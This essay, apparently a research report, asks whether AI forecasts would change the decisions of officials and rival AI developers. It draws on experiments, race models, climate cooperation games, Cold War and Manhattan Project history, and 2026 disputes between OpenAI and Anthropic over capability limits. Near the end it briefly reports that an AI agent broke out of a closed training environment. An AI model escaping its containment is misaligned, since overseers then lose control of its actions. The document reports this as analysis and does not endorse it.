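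Participants learned what scientists believed, but not what a carbon tax would cost or how much warming it would prevent. A forecast that AI is dangerous would have the same gap unless it also covered how a particular law would affect the danger. The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them with university degrees, and they read a single short message. People who hear the same thing from several trusted sources over a year might respond more.

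Even a large change in beliefs may change few people's choices. Suppose that 100 people put the risk from an AI system at 5%. Each has a threshold above which they would want to wait, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. Ten people have thresholds below 5% and already want to wait. If a forecast convinces everyone that the risk is 10%, only ten more will change sides. The other 80 now think the risk is twice as high but still want to proceed. So a weak average effect doesn't prove that facts are irrelevant. A weak average effect matters more for a public vote than for a decision by a few leaders, because a single chief executive with a threshold of 8% would switch from proceeding to waiting.

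Some psychologists have proposed that politics prevents people from understanding evidence, and that clever people are the worst affected. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional study. In one version, researchers tested a skin cream, and in another they compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that didn't. Both versions used the same numbers, which took some care to interpret. Suppose that 200 of 300 patients who used a cream recovered, compared with 90 of 100 who didn't. More of the recovered patients used the cream, but the recovery rate was 67% with it and 90% without it. Overall, 59% of the participants gave the wrong answer.

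People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun ban question, partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people checked the figures carefully only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

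This finding has mostly failed to replicate. If it were generally true, leaders and their expert staff might misuse forecasts more than ordinary voters would. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, using guns and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not. On guns, the topic Kahan and colleagues had used, the bias appeared only among the less numerate half.

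Stagnaro and colleagues cite ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) found political bias about immigration among 746 Western Europeans, but no extra polarisation among numerate participants. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no significant political bias when 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted figures about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

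So people do often read evidence in their side's favour, but the effect is usually modest, and being good with numbers probably reduces errors overall. Kahan and colleagues also explain why leaders might behave differently from their participants. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about gun laws changes nothing, but one who breaks with friends on the issue may lose them. A minister has a reason to get the answer right, because a mistake can do real harm, but also has more to lose than a voter by contradicting the party.

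In the most direct test with AI forecasts, reading them had little effect on people's policy views. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults. According to ScienceBlog, the survey took place in March 2024. Different groups read forecasts of human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed.

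Their views about when jobs would disappear hardly changed either. They may not have believed the forecast, or may have thought employers would be slow to use the technology. So the experiment is better evidence that a forecast can fail to persuade people than that people keep their policy views once persuaded.

Small studies could also miss real effects. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, another survey experiment, registered in 2026, has 1,500 planned participants, with 250 in each main group. A comparison between two groups of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The climate message's effect on people's own beliefs was less than half that size. The new experiment could therefore miss a small effect on policy views.

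### Mayors, city governments and security officials

Officials who control a budget have sometimes acted on what they learned. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one, officials were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones. In another, the researchers told some mayors that reminder letters are a simple and effective way to get people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

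This is probably the best evidence that information can change what governments do, because the researchers chose at random which mayors to inform and measured real policies. But nearly every mayor wants to collect the taxes people already owe. The letters are cheap, a mayor can stop sending them at any time, and no neighbouring town gains an advantage from them. The mayors were also told the effect of a specific action, while the climate message didn't include that information. Even so, only about one additional mayor adopted the policy for every ten who received the information.

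Some choices about AI resemble the one in the Brazilian study. A company might learn that a cheap test would catch most of a new model's dangerous abilities before release, or a government might learn that it could track AI progress with a few more staff. But a two-year pause is costly, hard to reverse and dependent on what rivals do, so the study gives little reason to think that information alone would lead to one.

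Officials can also draw biased conclusions from good evidence. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with officials and development workers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants changed their minds more when a programme did better than they expected than when it did worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Leaders with the same habits would respond more readily to a forecast of AI curing diseases than to one of AI causing harm, and might treat a rough estimate as a firm one.

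Inertia can stop a government from using evidence it has no reason to doubt. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of new wording or designs for their messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended little on the strength of the evidence and most on whether the city was already sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted about two-thirds of the changes to existing messages, but only about one in eight of the messages they had created for a trial. Someone was already responsible for sending the existing messages and only had to change the text.

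The cities had organised these trials themselves, so lack of access to the results wasn't the main obstacle. Forecasts about AI may likewise have more influence where an organisation already has a decision to make that depends on them. A company that has promised stronger security once its models reach a certain level of ability needs to know when that will happen. A government with no process for deciding whether to restrict a model may not act on even an excellent forecast.

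National security officials are more like the leaders in question, because they face rivals, secrecy and a risk of disaster. They are badly overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 officials from NATO countries and their partners. When they said they were 90% sure a statement was true, they were right less than 60% of the time. A few minutes of training improved their judgements, which suggests at least part of the problem is easy to correct. Friedman measured the officials' accuracy, not their decisions, so the training might not change what they decide.

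In an earlier study, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser asked national security professionals about hypothetical decisions. Those who read the chances of success in numbers were less willing to support risky action and more eager to gather more information than those who read them in words. But when officials had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. This is a reason to give leaders a good forecaster's numbers instead of asking them to produce their own.

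In this experiment, officials became more cautious without any change in their values. But it was a survey about hypothetical operations, and the risky choice was to act. In an AI race, a leader may think pausing is the risky choice, and more precise numbers could then make that leader less willing to pause.

Leaders may have other reasons to prefer words to numbers. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research that identified superforecasters, said at a June 2026 panel (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026) that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. He argued that prominent people gain little by giving a number, because they can at best tie with less prominent forecasters and may lose status if they are wrong. A politician who has publicly called a danger remote has a similar reason to avoid a numerical forecast of it.

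### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

Forecasters have advised governments and companies for years, but *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* says there is hardly any record of the results. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, knows of very few cases where a forecast demonstrably improved a decision. The author estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Through other work, the same movement can point to hundreds of millions of hens outside cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The author thinks that people enjoy forecasting so much that they mistake it for useful work.

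The $100 million is a rough total. The author added up grants from a funder's spreadsheets, and accepted a correction after the head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said it had not received the millions the post attributed to it. Much of the money went to platforms, tournaments and research on forecasting methods, and donors rarely paid anyone to present forecasts to a leader who had a decision to make. This weakens the argument that forecasts don't help leaders, though it strengthens the argument that donors spent the money badly.

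The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the evidence is confidential. According to the reply, the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, as well as research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. The institute has also advised senior American national security officials. The chief executive believes that some of this work affected important decisions.

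These claims may well be true. Consultants normally keep their advice to companies and security officials confidential, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that forecasting has failed. But outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast changed a company's policy or merely supported what its managers had already decided. The person making the claims also leads an organisation that depends on grants. A donor who cannot ask the companies and officials in confidence should probably give the claims little weight.

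The reply's public examples include citations of the institute's forecasts in the International AI Safety Report and several newspapers. These show that people read the forecasts, but not that anyone acted on them. A decision by Coefficient Giving is a better example. In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that those scores would do little to settle arguments about AI's effects. The chief executive says that these predictions partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better tests, and that its public call for proposals cites the tournament. If so, the predictions helped change a real decision. But Coefficient Giving already wanted to measure AI progress, controlled the money, and had paid for some of the institute's research, so it was more receptive than most governments would be.

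Another commenter gave an example from animal welfare, where research for a funder had concluded that growing meat from cells would be harder than enthusiasts expected. The commenter thought this had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars, because the funder had good alternatives, such as campaigns against cages. As with the mayors, the funder kept its goal and changed only its view of how to achieve it. A second commenter doubted that the research had moved people's beliefs in the right direction, and the discussion didn't settle this.

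The head of the Swift Centre said it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but withheld the details. The post's author replied that helping AI companies could do more harm than good. A company that uses forecasts well might build dangerous systems faster, and by its own standards its decisions would have improved. A funder who hopes to make the whole transition safer would therefore need more than evidence that forecasts help the people who use them.

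Others in the discussion thought the main benefit of forecasting came from the work of making a forecast. An adviser at Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends grants, had investigated a project to set up forecasting at a security think tank. Almost everyone the adviser interviewed valued having to define a question, bring disagreements into the open and state what would change their minds, and regarded accurate forecasts as a side effect. The adviser also knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. If the benefit comes from the process, an AI system that instantly produces an accurate number may help less than its accuracy suggests.

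The institute's chief executive shares several of the critics' concerns, replying that forecasting's effect so far has been "far from the dream" and that forecasters still struggle to match conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. But the chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let officials add confidential documents to their questions. These changes could remove some of the obstacles human forecasters faced, but they wouldn't make anybody responsible for acting on the answers.

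Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said at the Harvard panel that researchers often start from the academic literature and should instead start from questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, told the panel that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what happens next.

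Forecasters could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. Before showing officials a forecast, they could ask what the officials planned to do and what their thresholds for acting were. They could then record what the officials did and publish the results later, without names if necessary. One economist in the discussion is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in development work.

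## Whether better information calms or sharpens rivalry

A forecast can improve each leader's decisions and still make a deal between them harder to reach. Suppose two rival leaders are competing for a prize of 100, and the winner will take all of it. Each values an amount *x* at √*x*, so 100 is worth 10 to them and 25 is worth 5. If both think the odds are even, the contest is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to each, the same as a guaranteed 25. Both will therefore accept any split that gives each of them more than 25.

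Now suppose that each rival is 80% sure of winning. Each then values the contest at 64 and demands at least that much, so no split of 100 will satisfy both. A shared forecast of even odds makes a deal possible again.

But an accurate forecast might give one side a 90% chance. That side will demand 81, and the other will accept anything above 1. The stronger side's share must then fall between 81 and 99, a range of 18, whereas with even odds it could fall anywhere between 25 and 75, a range of 50. If both sides accept that the stronger one has a probability *q* of winning, the range is

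100 − 100*q*² − 100(1 − *q*)² = 200 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

which is largest at even odds and vanishes at certainty. A rival who is sure to win wants everything, and the other has nothing to bargain with.

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey described the first danger in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when fighting has brought them to agree. In the example, a deal is possible until both sides put their own chances above about 71%, so a little overconfidence does not rule one out. Excessive pessimism widens the range of possible deals. If each side puts its chances at only 40%, each will settle for 16, which leaves a range of 68. A forecast of even odds would narrow that range to 50.

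The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy insurance. Once everyone knows whose house will burn down, no insurer will cover it and nobody else needs cover. An agreement to share a prize is also a kind of insurance, because it protects each side against losing. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and the value of a share to each is its square root. If they agree on an even split before they know who is stronger, each gets 50, which has a value of 7.07. If they wait for a forecast that identifies the winner with certainty, each has an even chance of getting everything, which has a value of 10, or nothing, so the expected value is 5. If the forecast instead gives one of them a 90% chance and they split the prize 90 to 10, the expected value to each before the forecast is 6.32. Both therefore do best by agreeing before the forecast arrives.

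In 1989 Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, argued that treaty negotiators who can't tell how a rule will affect their own country have a reason to choose one they could accept whatever position their country ends up in. Similarly, AI companies that don't know which of them will lead in five years might all accept strict inspections of the leader. A company that expected to lead would be more likely to object.

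These arguments for ignorance have limits. The contest in the example destroys nothing, but if it destroyed a fifth of the prize, even a company certain to win would settle for 80, leaving 20 to bargain over. Ignorance also helps people sign an agreement more than it helps them keep it, because a company that has signed for 50 and then learns that it would win 100 has a reason to break its promise. This is the commitment problem Fearon described.

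### When rivals learn who is ahead

Carl Shulman, who proposed AI advisers for rival leaders, had earlier helped develop a model in which information makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

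Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it roughly a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so the other team has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader were any more careful. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

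If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Capability range (μ) and enmity (*e*) | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
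| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the third row, a team that knows only its own capability takes no risks if that capability is above 2. A disaster is therefore possible only if both teams are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. When the teams know both capabilities, a disaster is possible whenever the gap between them is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time. Openness is more dangerous here because close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

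The last row is an exception. Teams that are less averse to losing will give up if they know they are well behind, whereas a weak team that can't see how its rival is doing may gamble. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keeping it secret otherwise. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

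In this model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one side's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if *m* is 6 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

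In their main example, where enmity is high, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if *m* is above about 6, and safer if it is below. When luck matters more, a side gains less by cutting corners. Rivals who can see that they are close then become much more careful, while a weak side that can't see its rival becomes careful more slowly. Not knowing one's own capability is still never more dangerous than knowing it, but a real company has at least some idea of what it can do.

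A forecaster can change how decisive rivals think a race is, even if they can't easily change how decisive it actually is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress or feel sure about how the technology works. A reliable forecast that a given amount of computing power will produce a given level of AI could therefore make the race seem more decisive, even if it didn't show who was ahead.

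The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including theirs. That is sensible because the two papers give opposite advice about openness and differ mainly in how much luck they assume.

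### A safety warning can speed up a rival

Rivals can learn who is ahead from information about another subject, such as software security. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company also began helping defenders fix them. Competitors could infer from the announcement what Anthropic was now able to build. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

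*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of warnings that reach both defenders and competitors. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can have this kind of effect. OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

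In the model, a laboratory finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The danger is a reason not to, but advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a warning is also evidence that the laboratory publishing it is advanced, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the chance that the publisher is advanced is above 60%. If every laboratory published its findings, the rival would therefore always respond by speeding up.

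However, advanced laboratories lose more when a rival chases them, so only 18% of them publish warnings, compared with 28% of other laboratories. This lowers the proportion of advanced laboratories among those that publish warnings to exactly 60%, at which point the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings can therefore backfire. Raising the benefit of reporting from 4 to 7 on the model's scale almost doubles the number of warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one. The chance of an accident goes from slightly below what it would be without warnings to slightly above. A confidential channel to defenders works much better. When Ding adds one with the benefit at 4, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as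 without the channel.

This is not an argument for keeping quiet about dangers. Suppose a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It will then issue the warning only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival, and Ding proves that such warnings reduce the risk overall. The proof doesn't cover a company that wants publicity, or one whose warning protects its own customers while the race endangers everyone else. The numbers are also illustrations, not estimates of how real laboratories behave.

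A public forecast that a named company will have a dangerous system by June would reach the same two audiences. A forecast of the danger from systems across the industry would reveal less about who is ahead, and forecasters could give defenders the details in confidence.

### Knowing where the danger begins

Information about a shared danger can also make cooperation much easier. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Members could propose a target and make non-binding pledges.

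When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A member who bought none would save €6, but would lose €0.75 from the missing chips and €15 from the catastrophe. So nobody could gain by cheating if the others kept their word.

In other groups, the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, and nobody knew it until after they had paid. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each member, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip cost €1. Each chip was worth €2 to the ten members together, so they would all have gained if everyone had paid. But each did better by not paying, so uncertainty had turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

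Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 attempts, while groups that didn't know it failed in all 20. Uncertainty about the damage, which ranged from €10 to €20 in some groups, made no significant difference. But even the lowest damage, €10, was more than the €5.25 a member could save by cheating, so a better estimate wouldn't have changed anyone's best choice. A better estimate might matter more to leaders who doubt that a catastrophe would outweigh what they could gain.

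Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how precisely people must know the threshold. They tested ten groups for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Members who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
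| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Theory predicts a sudden change when the range is about 16 chips wide. If the range is 10 chips wide, an extra chip reduces the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the person who buys it. If it is 20 wide, an extra chip reduces the risk by five points, which is worth €0.75, less than the chip's price. So research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a great scientific success and would lead more people to keep their promises, but it would not make any group safe.

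Precise information may also come too late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold and received a better estimate in the sixth round. An estimate within 10% of the true value increased cooperation, though not reliably, and one within 30% didn't.

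Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that near a known threshold "nature herself enforces an agreement". For AI, the threshold might be how capable a system can become before safeguards fail. Nobody can locate that point to within a few per cent, and forecasters who have studied the question for weeks still disagree about whether there is much danger. Treaties can impose a clear penalty where nature doesn't, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer. An AI treaty might set a limit on computing power that inspectors could check and penalise any country that exceeded it.

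AI companies also have a reason to cheat that these students didn't, since no student could win a prize by getting ahead of the rest of the group. The results are therefore better evidence about cooperation against a danger than about cooperation between competitors.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to think they had lost the intercontinental missile race and to give way. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But the United States built faster instead of giving way. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

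This partly supports the hope that better forecasts would calm rivals, because an accurate estimate in 1957 would have removed one reason for the American build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it added over nine-tenths of them after discovering its mistake. It may have ordered some of these before the discovery, and officials may have feared that the Soviets would catch up. Still, learning that they were far ahead didn't persuade American leaders to stop. In the worked bargain, too, a side that learns it is much stronger has less reason to compromise.

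Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviets had proved their claims. They contrast this with the space race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the Americans hurried to launch their own within four months. They attribute the difference to the gap between the two sides, which was large and uncertain for missiles but small and public for satellites.

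That division of the evidence fits their model conveniently, but a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit is also evidence of progress on long-range missiles, so the Americans had public information about both races. South Africa is a clearer example of secrecy preventing a race. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

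The wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb sped up after forecasts of the technology improved. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then greatly increased its spending, which reached 0.4% of national income by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a race that sped up once it seemed more decisive. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so better forecasts weren't the only reason for the increase.

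Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. In 1947 he said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, so his decision, at least, depended on a factual error about a rival.

Late in 1944, Allied investigators in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and others worried about it until the test. Arthur Compton had compared that danger with slavery under the Nazis, a threat that had ended by the time of the test. *Information Hazards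 in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same research, cites Daniel Ellsberg's view that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become likely.

By 1945 the Manhattan Project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, had spent heavily on the bomb, and was thinking about its position after the war. News in 1944 that the country's rival was weak didn't stop the project, though such news might have prevented it in 1939. If this is typical, forecasts that a rival is weak will do the most good before a company or government has committed itself to a large programme. An American AI company that learned its Chinese competitors were years behind might similarly continue for profit, or because of an American rival.

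### Which forecasts calm rivals

Forecasts of a shared danger probably have the best chance of calming rivals, if the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed pace below that maximum. Whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

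Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each firm's profit growth rises by half of 20 − 10, or five percentage points a year. If a firm's rival is going to race anyway, the firm gains half of 20, or ten points, by racing too. In the version of the model with a constant risk, these two gains determine the outcome.

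| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety research | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms can't sustain a joint slowdown |
| 5% to 10% | Both a race and a joint slowdown are stable |
| Above 10% | A joint slowdown is stable and an all-out race is not |

A forecast that raised both firms' estimates from 4% to 7% could make a slowdown possible, even though the firms care only about profit. If a forecast instead lowered their estimates from 7% to 4%, it would end a slowdown.

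The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. If they can hide new systems, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a 15% annual discount on future profits, the paper's formulas imply that a slowdown can hold despite a detection delay of about two years when the risk is 6% and about eight years when it is 8%. Credible warnings of danger can therefore partly make up for weak inspections.

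Fernández Domingos and Han found something similar when they simulated how strategies would spread in their small race. When behaviour was only slightly random, always acting recklessly did best at a maximum risk of 10%, while at 90% the best strategy was to start safely and then respond to the rival's last move. That strategy requires each side to see the other's moves. A simulation with much more randomness matched their volunteers' behaviour better.

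But better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), firms can stop permanently but aren't sure that their rivals are rational enough to do the same. If they trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection makes stopping worthwhile again. A treaty with slightly better inspections could therefore do less good than its designers expect.

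Forecasts of relative strength can calm a rivalry or sharpen it. They help if both sides are overconfident, or if one wrongly thinks it is behind and is rushing to catch up. They are more dangerous if they show that two bitter rivals are nearly level and that a small lead will decide the race. Publishing is less risky if the forecast shows that the gap is large or that luck will matter a great deal.

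Forecasts of the likely winner are the hardest to defend as a way to calm rivals. They can correct mutual overconfidence, but when a forecast is confident, the two sides have less room for a deal, a deal no longer insures them against losing, and the weaker side may learn how long it has left to attack. A forecast that the outcome is highly uncertain has the opposite effect.

Funders can decide which forecasts to pay for and publish, but they can't control what people ask a general forecasting tool. A minister can ask it how dangerous the next AI systems will be, and can also ask it in private which country will build them first. If rivals want an agreement that depends on nobody knowing who will win, they may have to sign it before the tools can predict this well.

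## What divides leaders in six current disputes over AI

Leaders seldom publish their estimate of the risk or their threshold, the two numbers that the threshold test needs. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, vowed on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This doesn't reveal their threshold, because it compares never building, which the test values at 0, with a certain loss of control, which it values at −*L*. Anyone who thinks losing control is bad at all would make the same choice, whatever their threshold.

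Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a similar promise on the same day. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say how high the risk would have to be for Anthropic to stop.

Outsiders therefore have to infer thresholds from what the parties ask for and do. Stated reasons may be self-serving, so the best evidence is often how a company or government behaved after the facts changed.

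### Should companies agree on limits to capability?

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and note that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

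Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed about a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, take the probability *q* that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln(*q*), and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. If it improves to 1 in 10, its loss falls to 2.3 and its perplexity to 10. A limit would forbid companies from going below a set loss or perplexity until their safeguards were ready.

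Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to collaborate, and agreed that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers use this second stage of training to teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so two companies could stop at the same limit and one could still build a far more capable system without breaking the rule.

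This part of the dispute is factual, and a forecaster could help by predicting how much models with the same loss will differ in dangerous abilities, such as hacking, after another year of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's main objection loses most of its force if they differ very little, but Altman and Brockman need another measure if they differ a lot. Researchers could check the prediction within a year, and neither side's values seem to prevent that.

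Altman and Brockman don't propose a number for the first limit, or name anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that twelve days before the joint proposal, Altman told the *New York Times* that he and Brockman thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but that they differed over the risks and the steps needed to prevent it. These omissions probably make agreement easier for now, because two people with different estimates can sign a proposal without a number. Once it has one, one of them may find the limit too strict while the other finds it too loose.

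Rivalry will also matter more at that point. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and OpenAI responded by suspending work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Each company will presumably prefer a metric that constrains its competitors more than itself. Kaplan's objections may be both correct and convenient for Anthropic, as Pachocki's proposal may be for OpenAI. But both companies have now published figures that AI developers usually keep secret, which is slightly better evidence of sincerity than a statement that requires no sacrifice.

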